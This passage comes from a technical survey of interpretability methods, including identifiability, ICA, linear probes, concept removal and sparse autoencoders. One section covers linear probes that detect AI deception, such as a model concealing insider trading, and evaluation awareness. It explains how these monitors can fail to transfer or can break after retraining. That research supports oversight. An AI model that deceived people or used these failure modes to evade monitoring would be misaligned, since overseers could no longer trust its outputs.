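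| Queries and keys in plain attention | any invertible matrix, with its inverse transpose on the other side | query–key products | cosine between two keys |

Comparing activations by cosine similarity and labelling single neurons therefore require different justifications, and a layer may support one method but not the other.

One could object that training produces one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network even if other networks could have computed the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the angles are then properties of the weights together with the training procedure, and that anyone drawing a more general conclusion should show that the angles recur across training runs.

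### Does training choose an inner product?

Measuring angles requires an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors. The usual one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked whether training gives any reason to prefer this one.

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x) called an embedding, and has another vector γ(y), the unembedding, for each possible next word y. It then computes

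P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary. This formula is known as the softmax. Replacing λ by A⁻ᵀλ and γ by Aγ leaves every product the same. Adding a fixed vector to all the unembeddings also has no effect, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't favour one inner product over another. (The argument treats λ as free to be any function, whereas a real transformer may be able to produce only some of the alternatives.)

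Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which can remove part of the freedom. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus analysed simple linear models of the kind that recommend films, in which a user's vector and a film's vector multiply to give a predicted rating. Suppose two films have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by some number and divide the first coordinate of every user by it, all the predicted ratings stay the same, but the cosine doesn't:

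| First coordinate multiplied by | Film vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (6, 1) and (6, −1) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| ½ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| ¼ | (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) | −0.6 |

Steck and colleagues found that a penalty on the product of the two sets of vectors permits all such rescalings, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme solution, the cosine between any two different films is zero. A penalty on each set separately permits only rotations, which don't change the cosines, so the cosines are unique. But they depend partly on the penalty, which people usually choose to improve predictions rather than to make angles meaningful.

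Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on concepts. They treat a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same, such as male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't be in both French and Russian. An inner product is causal if it makes separable concepts orthogonal, or at right angles.

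The choice of inner product also determines how to convert between unembedding and embedding directions. Let γ_W be the direction from "king" to "queen" among the unembeddings, and λ_W the direction we would add to an embedding to make a female word more likely without affecting other separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product maps γ_W to λ_W if the model has enough separable concepts to span the whole space. We can then use the same concept direction to measure the concept and to steer the model's output.

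To estimate the inner product, they assume that learning one concept's value for a word picked at random from the vocabulary tells us almost nothing about a separable concept. For example, knowing that the word is French shouldn't reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. Orthogonality still doesn't determine the length of each concept's direction, and Park and colleagues choose the simplest option, which gives

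⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, a table of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. If we replace γ by Aγ, the covariance changes in exactly the way needed to leave the result the same. The formula therefore gives angles that don't depend on the arbitrary choice of A.

The angles do depend on the vocabulary. Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two axes stand for separable concepts. The formula makes the axes orthogonal, as it should. Adding two words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) makes the concepts correlated across the vocabulary, so the assumption fails and the formula puts the axes at 120 degrees. Counting common words more heavily than rare ones could have a similar effect.

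Park and colleagues found support for their causal inner product in the language model LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were close to orthogonal under it. The causal inner product is a well-defined criterion, but orthogonality alone is weak evidence that the network uses it, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for such models, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to later work that extended the approach to categories and hierarchies, arguing that the orthogonality results there are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

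### Can independence reveal the hidden factors?

Researchers have also tried to recover concepts from data without naming them first. They assume that an unknown function produced the data from a few independent factors, such as an object's size and the brightness of the scene. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding such factors. If the function is linear and at most one factor follows a bell curve, ICA recovers the factors but not their order or scale.

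Recovery fails without the linearity assumption. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, showed that independent components then always exist but are far from unique. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. We can describe each person by their height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. These two numbers are independent, and together they determine the person's height and weight. The same is true if we use the weight percentile and the height percentile among people of the same weight, so independence gives no reason to prefer either description. If both measurements follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, a person at (0.90, 0.50) in the first description is at about (0.74, 0.87) in the second.

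In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result for disentanglement, the attempt to train a network whose coordinates each capture one factor. For any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix all of them into new factors with the same joint distribution. If the factors follow bell curves of equal width, rotating the axes is enough. For example, if size and brightness are both 1 on a standard scale, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the values 1.41 and 0. The new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curves, and a network that turns the axes back before drawing the image would produce the same set of images. For other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a bell curve, rotates the factors and converts them back.

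The theorem rules out recovery from unlabelled data alone, however large the data set, but recovery may still be possible with further assumptions about the data and the model. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the disentanglement method.

Simplicity is one possible further assumption. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) studied networks that learn to turn pictures of one kind into another, such as handbags into matching shoes, without matched pairs. The training objective doesn't prevent such a network from turning striped bags into checked shoes and checked bags into striped ones. Galanti and colleagues suggest that networks usually avoid this because they learn one of the simplest mappings that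 fit. In their toy example, infinitely many functions map the points of one line segment evenly onto another, but a network with two hidden neurons can produce only two of them. These two are mirror images, so simplicity doesn't determine which end of the first segment goes with which end of the second.

People can also supply the concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a hidden space. They also assume that researchers have one unfiltered data set and others filtered by concept, such as one made up mostly of dark red objects. They prove that, under mild conditions, about n + 2 such data sets are enough to recover the values of n simple concepts, each up to a shift and a change of scale. The hidden space itself is determined only up to an invertible linear map, because nobody observes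 it directly. The guarantee for the concepts is fairly strong, but it covers only those that someone used to filter the data.

### What equivalent language models share

The softmax formula lets us recover more, because it links the vectors to probabilities we can observe. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021), Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved that two models with the same output probabilities for every input have the same final-layer representations up to an invertible linear map. Both models must use the softmax formula above and have embeddings of the same dimension d. The result also requires diversity, meaning that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span the whole space.

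The proof takes only a few lines. Choose a reference word y₀ and write γ₀(y) = γ(y) − γ(y₀). The log of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is λ(x)·γ₀(y), so this product must be the same in both models. Now choose d words whose vectors γ₀ point in independent directions, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. With primes marking the second model, we have Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x), and therefore

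λ(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀλ′(x)

The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every input. The diversity condition is easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer dimensions. If a linear readout can recover a concept from the final layer of one such model, each of the others also has a linear readout that can recover it. The matrix need not preserve angles or single neurons, and the theorem doesn't apply to earlier layers.

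In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow models with different dimensions. The linear map then connects only the parts of the two representations that affect the predictions. Suppose one model's embeddings fill three dimensions, but its unembeddings vary only within a plane. Components of the embeddings perpendicular to the plane add the same amount to every word's score, so distorting them in any way leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second model could lack the third dimension and still give the same probabilities.

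Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear patterns all equivalent models must share. For example, in some models, a linear readout of a text's embedding gives the probability that the model would answer "yes" if the next question were "Is the text written in English?" If the relevant directions lie in the part of the space that affects predictions, either every equivalent model has this property or none does. Equivalent models may not share parallel directions, however. The step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model and not in another, unless we ignore the parts of the space that don't affect predictions. The mathematics also doesn't require the words to have related meanings, so four random strings could form the same pattern.

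In practice, researchers often find parallel directions without removing the irrelevant parts. Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the output probabilities must narrow the range of models that training produces, possibly the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training algorithm. They also note that a perfect fit may be impossible, because the softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero and some sequences never occur in real text.

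### When outputs are only nearly the same

No two real training runs give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that the linear guarantee can fail completely when the probabilities are only close. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and is closely related to the usual training loss.

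The construction starts with a classifier whose embeddings form a cluster for each label, near that label's unembedding. A second classifier has the same arrangement of clusters, but with the labels shuffled among them. If the unembedding vectors are long, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so their output distributions nearly match. Yet no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other.

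| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Average correlation after the best linear matching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The reason is the small probabilities. Two models might both be almost certain that a picture shows a cat, while one gives "spaceship" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other gives it 1 in 10 million. This difference adds very little to the KL divergence, but the proof of linear identifiability uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which are about −9.2 and −16.1.

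Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. In one training run the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation after matching was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their output probabilities were not nearly identical. The example therefore shows that models with similar performance can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical probabilities can. Two dimensions also limit how many clusters can be next to each other, a constraint that might not apply in larger spaces.

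Nielsen and colleagues restore a guarantee of similar representations by using a stricter distance between models, which compares log-probabilities, including those of unlikely labels. If two models are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so with 1,000 dimensions the bound is useful only when ε is below 0.0005. The image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, much too far for the bound to be informative. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, which suggests that scale may help even when the bound is uninformative.

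### Earlier layers and the return of the axes

All of these results for softmax models concern the last layer, but researchers often label features in earlier layers. The near-identifiability results of Nelson and colleagues also cover earlier layers. Suppose training fixes a network's final output, and that the steps from some earlier layer to the output stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the activations at that layer in two training runs match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

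This freedom is narrower than the last layer's because later layers could cancel a general matrix A only by stretching some directions and shrinking others, which the condition limits. The limit has to be tight, though, since the square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and rises to 0.46 when L is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in real networks. It probably fits language models poorly, since many different texts lead to nearly the same prediction for the next word.

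Independence is useful again here. Nelson and colleagues apply linear ICA to the activations, which works because only a linear ambiguity remains. If ICA finds a clear solution, only the order and sign of the axes remain free. They tested this on pairs of models trained separately on the same data. The table gives the average mismatch as a fraction of the width of the representation. ICA used each model's activations separately, whereas the best rotation and the best linear map required matching activations from both models. In a related result, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) aim for dictionaries that are also unique up to order and sign.

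| Pair of models | Best reordering | ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA achieved 25% of the best rotation's improvement over reordering in the language models and 40% in the image models. It therefore removed some of the ambiguity, but the axes it found in the two runs still differed considerably, especially in the language models.

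Nelson and colleagues prove that the axes also match the factors that generated the data, provided certain conditions hold. They assume that the factors are independent, as in Locatello's theorem, and do not follow bell curves. They also assume that the network reconstructs its inputs perfectly and that the process that turns factors into data roughly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black background meets the last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. On four data sets of rendered or photographed scenes with known factors, ICA raised the average score for how well each coordinate captured a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. However, the comparison used the known factors to choose the training settings, so it shows the methods at their best.

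Nelson and colleagues also compared the ICA axes with randomly rotated ones on microscope images of cells. They trained a classifier to detect whether an experiment had altered a particular gene, then tested it on batches of images left out of training. The classifier used decision trees, which use one coordinate at a time, so its results depend on the choice of axes. For the gene MTOR, it scored 0.705 with the ICA axes and 0.679 with the random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also scored higher with the ICA axes for the other five genes. Both sets of axes contained the same information, so the difference came from how that information was divided among the axes.

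## Does a linear probe find the network's own direction for a concept?

ICA finds axes first and leaves people to name them afterwards, whereas a linear probe starts from a concept that someone has already named. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), comparing probes to thermometers at many points in a network. For an activation h, their probe computes

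p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights per label and b holds the offsets. For a yes-or-no concept this reduces to p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). If w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the activation (2, 0.5) scores 1.5, and the probe gives the concept a probability of 0.82.

Training adjusts only the probe, to minimise the cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one, but many different directions can reach the same lowest cross-entropy.

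Alain and Bengio found that probe error in ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. No layer can add information about the photograph, so the later layers must have made the existing information easier for a linear probe to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. They also put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, where the random weights alone cut probe error from 8% to 2%. Low probe error therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept during training.

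### Present, readable or used?

An activation contains information about a concept if some function, however complicated, can recover the concept from it. The concept is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the activation's values can recover it. The network uses the information if removing it would change the network's output.

A linear probe can miss information that the activations contain, even in two dimensions. Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "yes", (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "no", and all four are equally common. The product of the two numbers is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", but a logistic probe learns zero weights and gives every input a probability of one half.

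A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object.

### How powerful should a probe be?

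A powerful probe might itself learn the concept instead of reading it from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "run" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

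| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest can memorise nearly anything. Which layer looks best also depends on the score. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

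*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind control tasks. The tags are random, but the activations may encode which word is present, which is enough for a probe to look up its tag. High accuracy on random tags may therefore come partly from the representation. A good control has to target the specific shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so one of the controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

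Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They measure what a representation R reveals about a label T by mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once we know R. The network computes R from the sentence S, and processing can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences share a representation, we could in principle work back from R to S, and the two sides are equal. A language model's activations then contain exactly as much grammatical information as the text does. On this view, the most accurate probe is always the best, because it gives the closest estimate of the information present.

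Pimentel and colleagues' own results still depend on the probe. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.23 bits with activations from the language model BERT and to 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. For Basque, the remaining uncertainty is higher with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29). BERT's activations can't contain less information about part of speech than the word alone does, so the shortfall must come from the probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they leave open how to define that ease.

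Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a definition. Imagine that Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a probe and then correct its predictions, at a total cost of

L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

A label that the probe gave a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits to send, and one with a probability of one half takes a full bit. Memorising random tags requires a complicated probe, which itself takes many bits to send.

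| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Description length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |

At the embedding layer, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, while description length correctly ranks the real tags as better represented. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of them, and description length for none.

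All of these proposals still define their criterion in terms of a probe. Selectivity subtracts what the probe can memorise, mutual information assumes a perfect probe, and description length includes the probe's complexity. That complexity depends on which probes we choose to treat as simple. If simple means having small weights, multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix can change the description length, even though the best linear probe stays equally accurate.

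### Filters and patterns

Suppose we settle on linear probes and one gets every label right. Its weights may still point somewhere surprising, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed for recordings of brain activity. In their example, two channels measure

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, though it contains no trace of s. When s rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0).

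Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter, which extracts the signal, and (1, 0) the pattern, which shows where the signal appears. If the channels were neurons, s were "dog" and d were brightness, the second neuron would respond only to brightness, and the probe would subtract its activity to cancel the brightness in the first. Anyone who read the filter as a pattern would wrongly conclude that the second neuron responds to the absence of dogs.

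A filter w has a unique corresponding pattern,

a = Σw / Var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If s and d are independent with variance 1, then Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σw = (1, 0), as it should be. Filters and patterns are the readouts and activation directions that the symmetries of a network transform differently. Here the covariance of the data converts one into the other, much as the causal inner product does with the covariance of the vocabulary.

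The formula doesn't guarantee that the filter has isolated the right signal. Haufe and colleagues stress that the pattern is only as correct as the assumptions behind the filter. Estimating the pattern directly from labels can mix in other features that correlate with the concept. If s and d have a covariance of 0.5 because most of the dog photographs are bright, the covariance between the activations and s is (1.5, 0.5). The estimated pattern then includes some brightness, although the filter (1, −1) still recovers s exactly.

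For a yes-or-no concept, the simplest estimate of the pattern is the difference of means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Correcting it for covariance gives a filter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a family of directions that connects the two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the covariance-corrected filter, and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. We can apply it to another example from Haufe and colleagues, with class means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), variances 1.02 and 0.15, and covariance −0.30.

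| λ | Direction | Accuracy | Cosine with difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 99.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 97.7% | 0.71 |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 94.6% | 0.97 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 93.1% | 1 |

The most accurate direction gives the second coordinate twice as much weight as the first, even though the classes have the same average on the second coordinate. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights to logistic probes to prevent overfitting, and this can have a similar effect to raising λ. The strength of this penalty may therefore move the probe's direction from a filter towards a pattern.

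The differences can be much larger in language models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would follow the developer's or the user's instruction when the two conflicted.

| Pair of directions | Average absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and covariance-corrected | 0.022 |
| Difference of means and logistic | 0.069 |
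| Covariance-corrected and logistic | 0.296 |

The first figure is barely above what two random directions would give in a space of this size. At their best layers, the difference-of-means, logistic and covariance-corrected probes reached accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. But a classifier given only a description of the prompt, such as which instructions conflicted and how they were worded, reached 0.80. The difference-of-means probe may therefore have detected little beyond the type of prompt, so its difference from the others isn't clear evidence that one concept has several equally good directions.

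The better direction depends on the purpose. A filter suits detection because it cancels distractors. For changing how a model treats a concept, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends the difference of means, and reports that results on bird photographs improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern.

### Removing a direction and looking again

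If a network had only one direction for a concept, removing it should make the concept unreadable. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found that one removal is often not enough and developed iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Remove the component of every activation along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

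They applied this to word vectors that encoded whether a word had male or female associations. At first, a linear classifier told the two apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still contained information that a linear classifier could not recover.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing a probe's direction once can leave the concept readable. Suppose an activation stores the same yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y). A probe with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) or (3, −2) reads y perfectly. If the probe uses (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, 58 of 60 retrained probes scored within 0.02 of the original after one removal.

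Some of this persistence comes from removing the filter rather than the pattern. In the example with s and d, removing the filter (1, −1) leaves only the sum of the channels, s + 2d. If s is 1 or −1 and d follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one half, the sign of that sum still matches the sign of s 84% of the time. Removing the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves only d. Likewise, the difference of means for (y, y) points along (1, 1), and removing it erases both copies.

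More generally, removing the difference of means gives both classes the same average activation. Because the logistic loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss on each class is at least its loss at that class's average. When the averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every input the same score. This fits the finding in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that removing one direction, based on class means, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. A concept can therefore seem to occupy dozens of directions or only one, depending on the removal method.

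Removing a concept can also help test whether a network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer by nullspace projection and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before the removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
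|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property affected BERT's predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions. In this experiment, BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered BERT's accuracy by about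 1 percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

Removing a single direction can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a model doesn't use information that it does use. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the whole subspace that nullspace projection found destroyed almost all of it.

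### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the concept activation vector, a probe direction computed from examples of a concept and a contrast set of other examples. For "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of other images, and takes the direction at right angles to the boundary. The method then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

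The direction depends on the contrast images. Suppose one axis of the activations measures stripes and another measures how outdoor a scene looks, and the striped images average (1, 0.9). If the contrast images are plain indoor scenes averaging (0, 0.1), the difference of means is (1, 0.8), which mixes stripes with being outdoors. If they are plain outdoor scenes averaging (0, 0.9), the difference is (1, 0), which is purely stripes. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random contrast sets and reject vectors whose results aren't consistent. This guards against an unlucky choice of images, but not against a difference that all the contrast sets share, such as having fewer outdoor scenes than the striped images.

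Kim and colleagues also contrast related concepts directly, such as brown hair with black hair. The contrast set specifies the respect, in Goodman's sense, in which examples are compared, because "brown as opposed to black" and "brown as opposed to anything else" can have different directions in the same network.

### Do probes for truth and deception transfer?

The contrast set matters a lot for abstract concepts such as truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that probes trained to separate true from false statements could fail when the statements contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true from false in general and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated.

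Suppose true and false affirmative statements have the activations (1, 2) and (−1, −2), while true and false negated statements have (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements by difference of means has the direction (1, 2). It gives the true negated statement a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one a score of 3, so it gets every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds gives the direction (1, 0), which gets all four right. Both directions classify the affirmative statements correctly, so those examples alone could not have shown which direction would transfer to negated ones.

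Deception probes have sometimes transferred well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probability that a probe scored a deceptive response above an honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive ones. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors, including a linear probe, on a wider range of lies and found that they consistently missed some types. They performed worst when the transcript alone wasn't enough to tell whether the model had lied.

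When two probes for one concept point in different directions, comparing their weights doesn't tell us whether they disagree about the concept. We can compare their scores instead, which have the correlation

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

For the activation (y, y), the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) always give identical scores even though their cosine is 0, so the difference in direction is harmless. The truth probes (1, 2) and (1, 0) have a higher cosine, 0.45, but they give opposite answers for every negated statement because they detect different things. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by testing inputs on which the candidate concepts have different values.

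### When a detector is enough

Someone who wants a warning when a model is being deceptive may not care whether the probe has found the network's own direction. The probe works as a detector if its scores stay accurate on new topics, new kinds of deception and negated statements. For this purpose, it doesn't matter if another probe with different weights works equally well.

The defence depends on keeping the test data separate from every choice made in building the probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of 80 layers on each of six data sets, to detect whether a model was responding to a test. It then picked the best probe from each data set by its score on a seventh data set. Probes picked this way tend to score higher on the data used to select them than on other data, so they needed separate tests.

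Even a probe that transfers well may not be accurate enough to act on alone. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 97% of these while flagging 1% of honest responses. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 97 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

Changes to the model can also break a probe that passed every test on new inputs. When a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), probes with weights (1, 0) and (3, −2) both output y, so they pass and fail the same tests. If further training removes the first copy, leaving (0, y), the first probe always outputs zero and the second outputs −2y, which reverses every answer.

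## Do sparse autoencoders recover one set of features?

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would recover every feature a network uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this assumes a network has one objective decomposition into features.

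### What the training objective rewards

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, which has one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(Wh + b₁)

ĥ = Dz + b₂

Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a direction of length 1, and z gives the amount of each entry to add. The function σ sets most of the code to zero and usually keeps the rest positive. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

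‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that aren't sparse, often by adding up the numbers in z, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the popular TopK design, σ keeps only the k largest numbers, so no penalty is necessary.

Reconstruction alone would not determine which dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns. A dictionary made of the neuron axes and their opposites would reproduce every activation perfectly, and so would any rotation of it. Training therefore selects between dictionaries by sparsity, but the sparsest dictionary may not be the one a person would choose.

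Suppose every input shows a single red or blue circle or square. The activation has one axis for each of the four attributes, so a red circle gives (1, 0, 1, 0). One dictionary has an entry for each attribute. Another has an entry for each combination of colour and shape, such as (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) for "red circle". Both have four entries and reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| Dictionary | Code for a red circle | Active entries | Sum of the code |
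|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 1 × "red" + 1 × "circle" | 2 | 2 |
| Conjunctions | 1.41 × "red circle" | 1 | 1.41 |

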